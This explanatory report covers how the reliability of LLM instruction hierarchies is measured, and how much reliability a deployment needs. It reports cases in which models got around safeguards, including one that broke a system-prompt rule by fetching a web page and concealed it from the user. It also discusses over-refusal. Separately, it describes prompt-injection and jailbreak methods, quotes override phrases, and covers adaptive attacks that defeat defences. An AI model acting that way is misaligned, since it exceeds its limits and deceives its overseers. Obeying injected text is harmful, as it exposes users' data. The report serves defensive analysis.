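# How reliable an AI model's instruction hierarchy must be for a given deployment

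## Instruction hierarchies and how their failures are counted

A large language model is a program that continues text. When a company builds a product on one, that text comes from the company, the customer, and whoever wrote the web pages, emails or files the model opens. Any of it can contain instructions, and those instructions can conflict. An instruction hierarchy is the order of precedence that AI laboratories train a model to follow when they do.

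The order has four ranks. The system prompt ranks first. It is a block of text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user normally never sees. The operator ranks second, and is the business or person who deploys the model in a product and writes its standing instructions (some laboratories say "developer"). In many products the operator also writes the system prompt, so the top two ranks become one. They are separate when a laboratory or platform puts its own text above the operator's. The user ranks third. Tool output ranks last, and includes search results, file contents, incoming emails, and any other text the model retrieves while it works.

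Each boundary has its own kind of conflict. For example, a platform's system prompt prohibits purchases, but an operator's instructions tell the model to reorder printer ink when stock runs low. An operator sets up a bot to sell cars, and a user tells it to ignore its previous instructions and sell one for $1. A user asks an assistant to read the latest email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the entire inbox to someone named Bob. In each case, the model should follow the higher-ranked instruction, and it is a hierarchy failure if the model follows the lower-ranked one instead.

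Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to follow this order in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, the source of the car and inbox examples. At the time, models often gave a stranger's web page the same priority as the operator's text. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial examples of conflicting instructions. The resulting model resisted a wide range of attacks much better, including kinds absent from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

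A model that disregarded everything below the system prompt would be very secure but useless, because most lower-ranked instructions are fine. If a customer asks the car bot to answer in Spanish, it should. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction "aligned" with the ones above it, and they want the model to follow it. "Misaligned" instructions include open sabotage but also requests that are merely off the subject, such as asking the car bot to explain the Navier–Stokes equation. The hard part is working out what the higher-ranked text was for and whether the lower-ranked text fits that purpose. Suppose the system prompt asks for the main verbs in a sentence, and the sentence tells the model that it is now a greeting bot and must output "Howdy, partner!" The correct response is to list the verbs. A model that is too strict will over-refuse, which means rejecting a legitimate instruction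 because it resembles a forbidden or hostile one.

People measure adherence to an instruction hierarchy in percentages because no line of code decides which instructions a model follows. In an operating system, the processor blocks ordinary programs from operations reserved for the system's core, however the request is worded. A language model has no such gate. Special markers in its input show which passages came from the operator, the user or a tool, but the same network processes both markers and passages, and it learned from examples how much weight to give each passage. For misaligned instructions, the 2024 method trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. Enough of these examples produce a strong tendency to ignore such instructions, but no guarantee.

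Whether a model follows the instruction hierarchy can vary for two reasons. First, a model usually samples its output, assigning probabilities to the possible next words and drawing one, so it can obey the hierarchy on one run of a prompt and fail on the next. Second, conflicts between instructions differ in wording, length, language and setting, and a model may handle one phrasing perfectly and another badly. A failure rate of 1% could therefore mean that every conflict goes wrong one time in a hundred, or that one conflict in a hundred goes wrong every time. An attacker would much prefer the second model, because they could find the failing conflict and reuse it.

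### Attacks on the hierarchy

Some clashes, like the printer ink one, are accidental conflicts, which nobody created to subvert the model. The rest are deliberate. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants to make the model disobey a higher-ranked one. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in content that the model reads. The distinction matters partly because the attacker and the target differ. In a direct injection, the user is usually working against the operator, as with the $1 car. In an indirect one, an outsider is working against the user, who may only have asked for a summary.

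Indirect injection became a serious concern once models could use tools. An agent is a model that can take actions such as sending email, running code or filling in web forms. Agent hijacking is a prompt injection that makes an agent take actions for the attacker. Data exfiltration is moving private data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. The forwarded inbox is an example of both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes agents that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf as especially exposed, since an attacker needs the first ability to reach the data and the second to send it out.

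Jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass the safety behaviour a model learned in training, are a related problem. They often involve no conflict between ranks, because they need not contradict anything an operator or user wrote.

Anthropic and OpenAI use the term "prompt injection" differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Anthropic reserves it for malicious instructions hidden in tool results, so its prompt-injection rates exclude direct attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the term to both direct attacks and those hidden in tool results, and labels the direct ones "instruction hierarchy" violations.

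### A rate of what?

Suppose a support bot handles a million conversations a year. The operator's instructions conflict with the user's in one conversation in 500, and the bot handles 1% of those conflicts wrongly. That makes 2,000 conflicts and 20 failures a year. The operator can truthfully report a failure rate of 1% per conflict, a failure rate of 0.002% per conversation, or 20 failures a year. If traffic doubles, the yearly count doubles too, even if the model hasn't changed.

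Published figures vary in the same way. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 before release and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). In one case, the system prompt told the model not to fetch web addresses with command-line tools. The model mentioned the rule in its written reasoning, argued for going ahead anyway, and fetched the page without telling the user. The denominator is all the monitored traffic, which presumably includes a great many completions in which no restriction blocked what the model was trying to do.

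OpenAI ran a related test that started each run just after a model had hit a barrier, such as a denied login or a content restriction, and counted how often the model looked for a way round it. GPT-6 Astra did so in 19% of runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 64%. These were mostly low-stakes situations with the surrounding safeguards switched off. The 19% and 0.01% figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's test counts only occasions for misbehaviour while the other test counts everything. They therefore don't show that one company's model is about two thousand times worse behaved than the other's.

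When someone is attacking the system, failures can also be counted per attempt or per scenario. The attempt-level rate is the share of individual attack attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of a stated number of attempts succeeds. Each scenario combines a task for the agent with a harmful goal for the attacker.

Anthropic published both for coding agents. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks by search and reinforcement learning. It made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table gives the results for models in "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before acting. "Probes" are added safeguards that inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

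| Model (with thinking) | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

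With no added safeguards, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or 0.56% (40 scenarios at 200 attempts each). An operator who sees only the first column might conclude that attacks on this model almost never work, while one who sees only the second might conclude that the attacker gets in about a third of the time, and both would be reading the same data correctly.

The 45 successes were also concentrated in 13 of the 40 scenarios, whereas random scattering would have spread them over about 27. In each of the 27 remaining scenarios, the attacker failed on all 200 attempts. Within the 13, it succeeded on about 1.7% of attempts on average, three times the overall rate of 0.56%. An operator would want to know which group of scenarios the planned deployment resembles.

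The choice of count also changes how large an improvement looks. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attempt-level rate fell by a factor of more than twelve, while the number of scenarios with a success fell only from 23 to 13. In the bottom row, the two counts move in opposite directions. With probes switched on, slightly fewer attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 (roughly 33, down from 36), but the successes were spread across 11 scenarios instead of 8. This shift is small enough to be chance. Still, a safeguard can reduce the total number of successful attacks without reducing the number of scenarios where an attack works.

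In Anthropic's test of computer use, in which the model operates a graphical screen, Opus 5 with thinking and no added safeguards had an attempt-level rate of 0.54%, which differs from its coding rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The test had 14 scenarios, again with 200 attempts each, and all of the about 15 successes came in a single scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The scenario-level rate was therefore 7%, compared with 33% in coding.

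A scenario-level rate means little without the number of attempts per scenario. In Anthropic's browser test, professional red-teamers (people hired to break a system) attacked Opus 5 with thinking in 129 environments, and 3.70% of attempts succeeded, more than six times the per-attempt rate in coding. The scenario-level rate was lower than in coding, with at least one success in 11 of the 129 environments (8.5%) compared with 13 of 40 (32.5%). But the browser attackers had 10 attempts per environment, while Shade had 200, and more attempts give more chances for at least one success. With the company's strongest safeguards on, which combine probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, no attack in the browser test succeeded.

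These figures do not forecast what will happen to a customer. Anthropic describes its test conditions as deliberately permissive because the attacker could tune its methods on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection with each attempt. This suggests that the rates overstate the danger. In the coding test, though, Shade tuned its attacks on earlier models before using them on the new ones, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better than 13 in 40. To estimate the expected number of failures per year from any of these rates, an operator also needs to know how many attacks the deployment will meet, which no system card can supply.

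### Direct and indirect attacks

A failure rate depends as much on the channel an attack arrives through as on the denominator. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra held to the hierarchy in 99.99% of queries containing a direct attack and 99.79% of those containing an indirect one. The failure rates are therefore 0.01% (one in 10,000) and 0.21% (roughly one in 500). The previous model failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in the preceding generation, with low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks arriving through tools and external content.

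The smaller models in Astra's family show a wider gap between direct and indirect attacks. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives scores of 99.99% on direct attacks and 97.13% on indirect ones for GPT-6 Sol, and 99.79% and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. Sol therefore matches Astra when the user is the attacker, but fails nearly fourteen times as often as Astra when the attack comes through a tool. An operator comparing only their direct scores would see no difference. Luna, which the report says is the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, failed on 4.2% of indirect attacks, or about one in 24.

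One likely reason indirect attacks work so much more often is that tool output is full of instructions the agent is supposed to use, though these figures don't establish the cause. A coding agent that opens a project's setup guide, for example, has to run the commands in it to do its job. Telling a planted command from a legitimate one is harder than noticing that a customer has asked for a $1 car.

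Both of OpenAI's figures come from attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI introduced in July to find weaknesses before release (*GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so a score of 99.99% is good evidence that a model resists that family of attacks but weaker evidence that it resists other kinds.

Results are worse on an outside benchmark. Gray Swan runs a public competition in indirect prompt injection and keeps the attacks that work against many models. On 1,810 of these attacks, OpenAI estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark, also with 15 attempts.

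GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both sets of results, at 27.0% in one and 20.0% in the other. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the competition's first round of 2026, and OpenAI's larger set added attacks from the second. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% probably gives some indication of which model is more robust, but the ratio between them shouldn't be taken literally. A change in the list of attacks moved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by seven percentage points even though the benchmark, channel and number of attempts were the same.

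An operator choosing a model can thus find accurate failure rates ranging from 0.01% to well over 30%. For a bot that answers questions about a shop's opening hours, the share of ordinary instruction conflicts it gets wrong may be the only rate that matters. For an agent that can open a payroll file and send email, that share could be very low while a single indirect injection, tried often enough, still gets the agent to email out the payroll data. Which rate has to be low, and how low, therefore depends on the use.

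## Accidental conflicts and brand personas

Accidental failures of the instruction hierarchy, in which nobody is attacking the assistant, are the ones whose harm is easiest to estimate. For example, a retailer's system prompt might tell its assistant to answer in English and give it a name and a relentlessly cheerful manner. The assistant fails if it switches to French at the request of a customer who is more comfortable in French, or drops the persona at the request of a customer with a broken kettle. It also fails if an employee asks it to summarize a supplier's manual and it emails a form to head office because a line in the manual tells the reader to.

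Users often create these conflicts without knowing that a rule exists. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave, gives the example of an airline that forbids its bot to discuss the weather even when a passenger asks. The rule looks odd, but a new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays and would follow it, and the model should do the same. The constitution also lets operators stop users from changing the language of the replies.

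Sometimes the problem is the operator's wording. The instruction "speak only in formal English" could be a rule about English or a rule about formality, so it is unclear whether a customer who wants French should get it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* advises operators who want only English to add that the rule applies even if users ask for, or write in, another language. An operator who leaves that out will count some gaps in the prompt as model failures.

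### Expected loss

For accidental conflicts, four numbers give the expected loss:

yearly loss = interactions × share with a conflict × failure rate per conflict × loss per failure

The support bot in the previous section has a million conversations a year, with 2,000 conflicts, and handles 1% of those conflicts wrongly. These first three numbers give 20 failures a year. The fourth number is the average loss from one failure.

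Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, observe that most real-world use involves no conflict. The share of conversations with a conflict is therefore usually small, which can make up for a mediocre failure rate. A bot that encounters a conflict once in 5,000 conversations and fails on 10% of those conflicts produces the same 20 failures a year.

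Loss per failure is the hardest of the four to estimate. A slip in the persona costs close to nothing. A wrong statement about money costs more, as in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a death in the family, that he could buy a ticket first and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees. The error was an ordinary wrong answer rather than a hierarchy failure, since no user or document had led the bot to disregard an instruction. But a customer who relies on a wrong answer loses the same amount whatever caused it. Even if all 20 of the support bot's yearly failures led to an award of that size, the total would be about C$16,000.

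The failure rate in the formula is an average, which is the right measure for accidental conflicts. Suppose conflicts of type *i* make up a share *qᵢ* of all the conflicts a bot meets, and the model fails on a fraction *pᵢ* of them. The failure rate per conflict is then the sum of *qᵢ × pᵢ* over all the types. This holds even if the *pᵢ* vary widely, as long as the *qᵢ* don't depend on them, and in ordinary use they don't. A customer who speaks French, for example, will write in French whether or not the model is bad at sticking to English. Customers aren't looking for conflicts the model handles badly, so how often they run into them depends only on what they need from the bot.

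The number of failures is also fairly steady from year to year. If failures are independent, 2,000 conflicts a year at a 1% failure rate produce an average of 20 failures, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.4. Nearly every year should have between 10 and 30 failures, which a retailer can budget for as it does for breakages.

### Where the average misleads

The average failure rate is misleading if the model misreads a rule the same way for every user, or if one rare accident does more harm than all the ordinary failures combined.

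As the previous section noted, a 1% failure rate can come from one conflict in a hundred that fails every time. If that conflict involves an operator's wording of "answer in English", every customer who asks for French gets the same misreading. The failures are then not independent, so the range of 10 to 30 a year doesn't apply.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, found something close to this in models that are now old. They took 100 everyday writing tasks and made the system prompt and the user contradict each other on one checkable point, such as whether to write in English or French, or whether to use at least 300 words or fewer than 50. On average, the six models obeyed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, though each followed such instructions at least about three-quarters of the time when nothing contradicted them. The models also tended to follow particular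 instructions whichever message contained them. An operator whose rule matched that tendency would have concluded that the hierarchy worked, even though it would have failed with many customers if the rule had gone against the tendency.

Newer models do much better, but their failures can still cluster. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines a model that follows the user by default when the user and the system prompt disagree about output format. If the operator's software expects structured data, it breaks for every user who asks for a friendly paragraph instead. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tested every pairing of six languages across the higher- and lower-ranked instructions, and compliance varied with the pairing. A rule could therefore fail mostly for customers who speak one language, and they would reasonably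 feel that the product doesn't work.

A systematic misreading is easy to find because it happens on nearly every try, so a dozen test conversations per rule before launch should expose it. A failure that happens one time in a hundred would probably go unnoticed in the same dozen tries (the chance is 0.99¹², about 89%). The operator needs to repeat the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes.

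Rare accidents are harder to spot. Suppose 9,999 failures in 10,000 cost $5 each and the remaining one costs $1 million. The true average is about $105 per failure, and $100 of that comes from an event that an operator with 20 failures a year should expect once in 500 years. The operator's own records will show an average of $5. A million-dollar accident is hard to imagine for a bot that only talks, but easier to imagine for one that can delete files or move money. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 records the model breaking an explicit system-prompt rule with no attacker present, so an operator can't assume that a costly failure requires an attacker.

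### Failure rates on mostly harmless requests

*IH-BENCHMARK*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer, offers the broadest set of failure rates that an operator could put into the formula. Most of the lower-ranked requests in the test are harmless in themselves, so it is closer to everyday conflicts than a test built around theft or sabotage.

The benchmark has 2,323 scenarios with a conflict. In 499 of them, a user's request clashes with the system prompt, as when the user asks the model to say a word the prompt forbids. In the other 1,824, text returned by a tool clashes with the user's task. For example, a shopper asks about a product, and the product description contains an instruction to search for something else. A further 365 scenarios contain no conflict and test whether the model can do the job at all. Each run is graded pass or fail, by code alone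 in most scenarios and with a language model as an additional judge in 1,103.

The researchers ran 32 model configurations five times each. On average, models failed to follow the system prompt in 15.4% of its conflicts with users, and failed to follow the user in 30.4% of conflicts with tool output. Both rates are far above the 1% in the support-bot example, but they varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort failed on 1.7% of user conflicts and 2.8% of tool conflicts, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed every tool conflict. Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model, failed on 39.6% of user conflicts and 94.6% of tool conflicts. All 32 configurations are older than GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.

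The table breaks the averages down by what the higher-ranked instruction was meant to control.

| What the higher-ranked instruction controls | Compliance, system prompt over user | Compliance, user over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and attitude to the brand | 93.8% | – |
| Arguments and targets of a tool call | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Language, wording and layout | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5% | 66.7% |
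| Disclosure of information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Keeping to the user's task | – | 66.6% |

Models usually followed brand rules, staying within a single permitted topic in 97.1% of cases and not disparaging the operator's brand in 96.4%. The benchmark does not test whether an assistant keeps its name and manner, but these results are the closest measures, and they suggest that a retailer's persona is among the safer things to control with a system prompt.

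When the conflicting text comes from a tool, models resist instructions to take unauthorized actions better than instructions to change their answer. Instructions hidden in a support ticket that told the model to close other customers' tickets failed 94.0% of the time. An instruction to reply in another language failed only 45.9% of the time, and one to misreport what the tool had returned failed 45.4% of the time. This is possibly because laboratories train specifically against harmful actions, and McCauley and colleagues say they can't rule out an overlap with such training. The pattern is mostly good news for operators, because a reply in the wrong language usually does little harm, while closing a customer's ticket may do more. It is a bigger concern for a product whose purpose is to report accurately what a document contains.

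The pattern doesn't carry over to conflicts with users. There, the weakest category was the choice of tools. A complete ban on tools held in 53.2% of cases, the lowest rate in that category, while a ban on one named tool held in 89.5%. An operator who wants a bot that never uses tools would do better to remove them than to ask the model not to use them.

These averages don't predict how often a model will fail in a particular product. McCauley and colleagues give each category equal weight and state that the categories don't reflect how often incidents happen in deployment or how severe they are. The operator has to supply the *qᵢ*. If four-fifths of a shop's conflicts concern topics and brand, and one-fifth concern language or layout, the average model's failure rate is 0.8 × 6.2% + 0.2 × 15.5%, or about 8%, roughly half the headline figure of 15.4%.

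Some failures also have nothing to do with rank. In scenarios without a conflict, models still failed 3.4% of the time in the user half of the benchmark and 1.7% in the tool half. The tool half also includes some fairly elaborate attempts to mislead, such as fake formatting that makes an instruction look as if it came from outside the document, which a stray line in a manual wouldn't have. When the benchmark simply appended the instruction to the tool's output, compliance was 75.4%, compared with 64.0% for the most elaborate version. The plain version is the better guide to accidents, though its instruction is still addressed to the model, while a line in a manual is normally written for a human reader.

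Models may be slightly less likely to follow the system prompt when a user conflicts with it by accident. When the system prompt banned the word "example", some test users asked the model to say it, while others asked what "e.g." means and requested a couple of examples. Compliance with the system prompt was 85.8% for direct requests of this kind and 83.1% for indirect ones. The gap is small on average but larger for some strong models, such as Grok 4.20 with reasoning, which dropped from 96.3% to 86.3%. The conflict is easier to recognize in an open challenge than in an ordinary question, which is what most customers ask.

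Operators can reduce the failure rate with small changes to the prompt. Adding a few clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of direct requests, which cut failures by more than two-thirds. Warnings about tool output helped less, raising compliance from 63.4% with no warning to 76.2% with a detailed one. The benefit also varied widely between models, so an operator has to test the warning on the model it plans to use. Grok 4.20 with reasoning went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same point and reached only 35.2%.

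### What greater adherence costs

Training can also lower the rate of hierarchy failures, but stricter models can become worse at other tasks. The obvious drawback is over-refusal, and the loss from it should be estimated separately: interactions × share that are harmless requests resembling a forbidden one × over-refusal rate × loss per refusal. If these harmless lookalikes are much more common than real conflicts, a small rise in over-refusal can cancel the benefit of a large drop in hierarchy failures.

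OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes over-refusal as a shortcut that models learn in training. A model rewarded for protecting passwords can earn the reward by refusing whenever a password comes up, even when the system prompt says the password isn't confidential. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set meant to prevent that shortcut. Each task pairs a simple high-ranked rule, such as answering only in valid JSON (a structured data format), with a slot for a lower-ranked message. During training, a second model fills the slot with whatever seems most likely to make the first model break the rule, and a short program checks the result. Some tasks are harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

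The researchers applied this to GPT-5 Mini and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R. On an internal set of conversations in which the user and system prompt conflict, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.95, so the failure rate fell from 16% to 5%. These conversations came from people trying to break earlier models, so the figures don't translate directly into a failure rate for ordinary customers. On a test closer to everyday use, in which a maths tutor must help a student without giving away the answer, the score rose from 0.96 to 0.99.

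Over-refusal did not get worse overall after the training. The share of harmless requests handled correctly rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on tasks similar to the training set and slipped from 0.91 to 0.90 on an outside test. However, GPT-5 Mini did worse in ordinary chats, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%. A score meant to reflect which style of response users prefer also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40. Results on hard science and maths questions held steady.

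Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, and per conversation they are. But a decline in general quality affects every conversation, whereas better adherence helps only where there is a conflict. If the support bot ran on this model, a drop in the failure rate from 16% to 5% would prevent 220 failures among its 2,000 yearly conflicts. Over a million conversations, a five-point drop in the win rate would mean 50,000 fewer answers that beat o1's, or about 227 for every failure prevented. Each of those answers may be only slightly worse, and the comparison used a private set of valuable work questions that may be very different from a support bot's traffic. Still, an operator whose bot faces few conflicts, and whose failures do little harm, could reasonably prefer the less obedient model.

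The researchers also trained a version without the harmless lookalikes. It was slightly stricter, with an average robustness score of 0.957 compared with 0.941 for the full mixture. But it refused more harmless requests, which lowered its over-refusal score from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. For a brand's chatbot, the gain in adherence would be far too small to justify these losses.

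The trade-off isn't fixed, however. Chen and colleagues trained two small open models on pairs of instructions that each try to process the other. For instance, the system prompt asks the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message asks it to swap upper and lower case throughout the system prompt. The researchers measured performance under conflict as a share of performance without one. Qwen3.5-9B gained 34.3 points on that measure, and its average performance on tasks with no conflict went up by 1.7 points. Gemma4-12B-it gained 19.4 points under conflict but lost 1.1 on tasks with no conflict. In a few categories the models did better with a conflict than without, which the researchers regard as a sign of over-defence. They did not test against attackers who adapt to the new models, but that omission matters much less for accidental conflicts.

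### Failures that users provoke for fun

Some users try to make a chatbot misbehave just for fun. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD in Britain, could not get its chatbot to help with a missing parcel. He told it to disregard its rules and swear, which it did, and then had it write a poem about how useless DPD was. His screenshots spread widely. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat.

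A month earlier, Chris Bakke had tried something similar on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership. He instructed its chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then asked for a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and the bot agreed. The dealership did not sell a car at that price, and it took the bot down.

These are borderline cases for the loss formula. Both men were looking for a weak spot, so the *qᵢ* were no longer independent of the *pᵢ*, but they wanted a joke and had little reason to continue once they had it. A wrong-language reply does about the same harm every time, whereas the first screenshot of a swearing chatbot is news and later ones get much less attention. Most of the damage therefore depends on whether the chatbot swears at all, and very little on how often.

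The operator of a busy chatbot should probably assume that it will disparage the brand at some point. Even the 96.4% compliance that McCauley and colleagues measured for rules against doing so leaves about one failure in 28 such requests, and a popular bot will talk to many annoyed customers. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the bot can do besides talk. DPD and the Watsonville dealership each lost the use of a chatbot and were embarrassed. If the dealership's bot had been able to issue the invoice, the dealership could have lost a car as well.

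## Why a low average failure rate can mislead when someone is attacking

An average failure rate is a useful measure when conflicts arise by accident, but attackers choose the requests that the model handles badly. If a model mishandles one kind of conflict in a hundred, customers will run into that kind about 1% of the time, while an attacker who knows about it will use it in every request.

Security engineers were writing about this difference long before language models. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that let, say, a bank's computer check who it is dealing with. Most involve only two to five messages and ought to be easy to get right, yet experts kept publishing broken ones because an opponent can alter the messages. Anderson and Needham compare designing for such a network to programming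 a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call it Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's, where things merely go wrong. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) distinguishes reliable software, which has to withstand random errors, from secure software, which has to withstand someone intelligent who wants it to fail.

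Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card, so that its cash machines could work while the mainframe was busy. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal discovered that he could use his own PIN to withdraw money from other people's accounts. Honest customers would never have run into the flaw, so a test on ordinary withdrawals would have given a failure rate of zero.

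### Two assistants with the same failure rate

Two assistants can each get 1% of instruction conflicts wrong in different ways. Assistant A fails at random, with a 1% chance of failure on any conflict, so it would probably get the same conflict right on a second try. Assistant B always fails when a conflict involves a recipe and handles every other conflict correctly. Recipes make up 1% of the conflicts that customers bring.

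An operator with 2,000 accidental conflicts a year would see about 20 failures from either assistant. The yearly totals would also vary by the same amount, so the operator couldn't use them to tell the assistants apart. In the earlier notation, A has *pᵢ* = 0.01 for every type of conflict, B has *pᵢ* = 1 for recipes and 0 for everything else, and the sum of *qᵢ × pᵢ* is 0.01 for both.

An attacker can choose the *qᵢ*. This doesn't help them against A, because every type of conflict fails equally often. But an attacker who knows that B fails on recipes can send only recipes, which raises the failure rate from 1% to 100%. Customers see the average of the *pᵢ*, weighted by what they happen to need, while an attacker can raise the failure rate to the largest *pᵢ* they can find.

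A is still not safe against an attacker with unlimited tries, who will get through after about 100 of them on average. An attacker who knows nothing about B and sends it the same mix of requests as ordinary customers will also need about 100 tries to find a recipe. A second success takes about 100 more tries against A, but only one against B.

The remedies differ too. An operator could run A twice on every request and act only if both runs agree, which would let through about one bad result in 10,000 requests. Running B twice wouldn't help, because both runs would fail on the same recipes. A simple filter would fix B once someone worked out what was wrong with it, but no filter would fix A.

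Real models fall in between. Opus 5's failures in Anthropic's computer-use test were confined to one scenario, as with B, but even in that scenario most attack attempts failed, as with A.

### The argument that 99% is a failing grade

Simon Willison, a software developer who was among the people who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, thinks that averages are the wrong way to judge a defence. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) wrote, "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." He argued that if an attack has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker will find it. He was responding to an article in *The Economist* that urged AI engineers to build in redundancy, as Victorian builders did because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison mostly agreed that software based on language models needs tolerances and redundancy, but he made an exception for security.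 Victorian builders had to plan for bad iron, but not for someone searching for the weakest girder to exploit it.

Willison (2025) thinks it is reasonable to want a fix for prompt injection that works every time when used correctly, despite the usual objection that no security fix is perfect, so a 99% fix is still worth having. His example is SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A careless program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the visitor types something that the database reads as part of the command. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. They work every time if the programmer uses them correctly, and a programmer who makes a mistake can correct it and be fully protected again.

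Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The system has failures.
2. An attacker can search for them.
3. An attacker who finds one can use it again.
4. One success is enough to do the harm.

If all four are true, the average failure rate gives the operator little more than a rough idea of how long the attacker's search will take. But each is false in some deployments.

### Whether there is a failure to find

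It's hard to dispute that language models have failures. Even GPT-6 Astra's 99.99% score on direct attacks leaves one failure in 10,000, and a test with no failures shows only that the testers didn't find one. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in the general case, though he says developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A commenter on his post replied that the paper behind the impossibility claim is about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. But current models read everything as a single stream, so operators have to assume that failures exist.

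Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a model trained on the instruction hierarchy, the security researcher Johann Rehberger gave it a system prompt that contained a secret code and a rule against sharing it. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* (2024), he reported that a single user message got the model to take on a new identity and print the code. Rehberger acknowledged some improvements, such as injections fading sooner as a conversation went on, but concluded that system instructions are not a security boundary and that developers shouldn't rely on them alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

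That model is long out of date and current ones are far harder to fool, but Rehberger's conclusion doesn't depend on the failure rate. A security boundary is something a less privileged party can't cross however they word the request, such as a processor's check on which programs may perform reserved operations. A model that fails once in 10,000 attacks is much better than one that fails half the time, but it still doesn't meet that definition.

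The premise is false where ordinary code, rather than the model, blocks the harmful action. A support bot with no email tool can't forward anyone's inbox, whatever a customer persuades it to attempt. Willison's own remedy works this way. He recommends removing one part of the "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way of sending data out), usually the last. Without a way of sending data out, the model may still fail as often as before, but it can't send the data to the attacker.

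### Whether an attacker can search

Until late 2025, researchers often tested a defence by replaying a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that such tests establish little. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team used adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises based on how the target responded to earlier ones. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

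Two defences that emphasize the user's real task in the prompt let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks on a benchmark of agent tasks, but attacks adapted to these defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model fine-tuned to resist injections, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. They also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four detectors, which are separate programs that screen text for attacks, and 71% of the time against the fourth. In a contest with more than 500 human participants, the contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, compared with 69% for an automated search.

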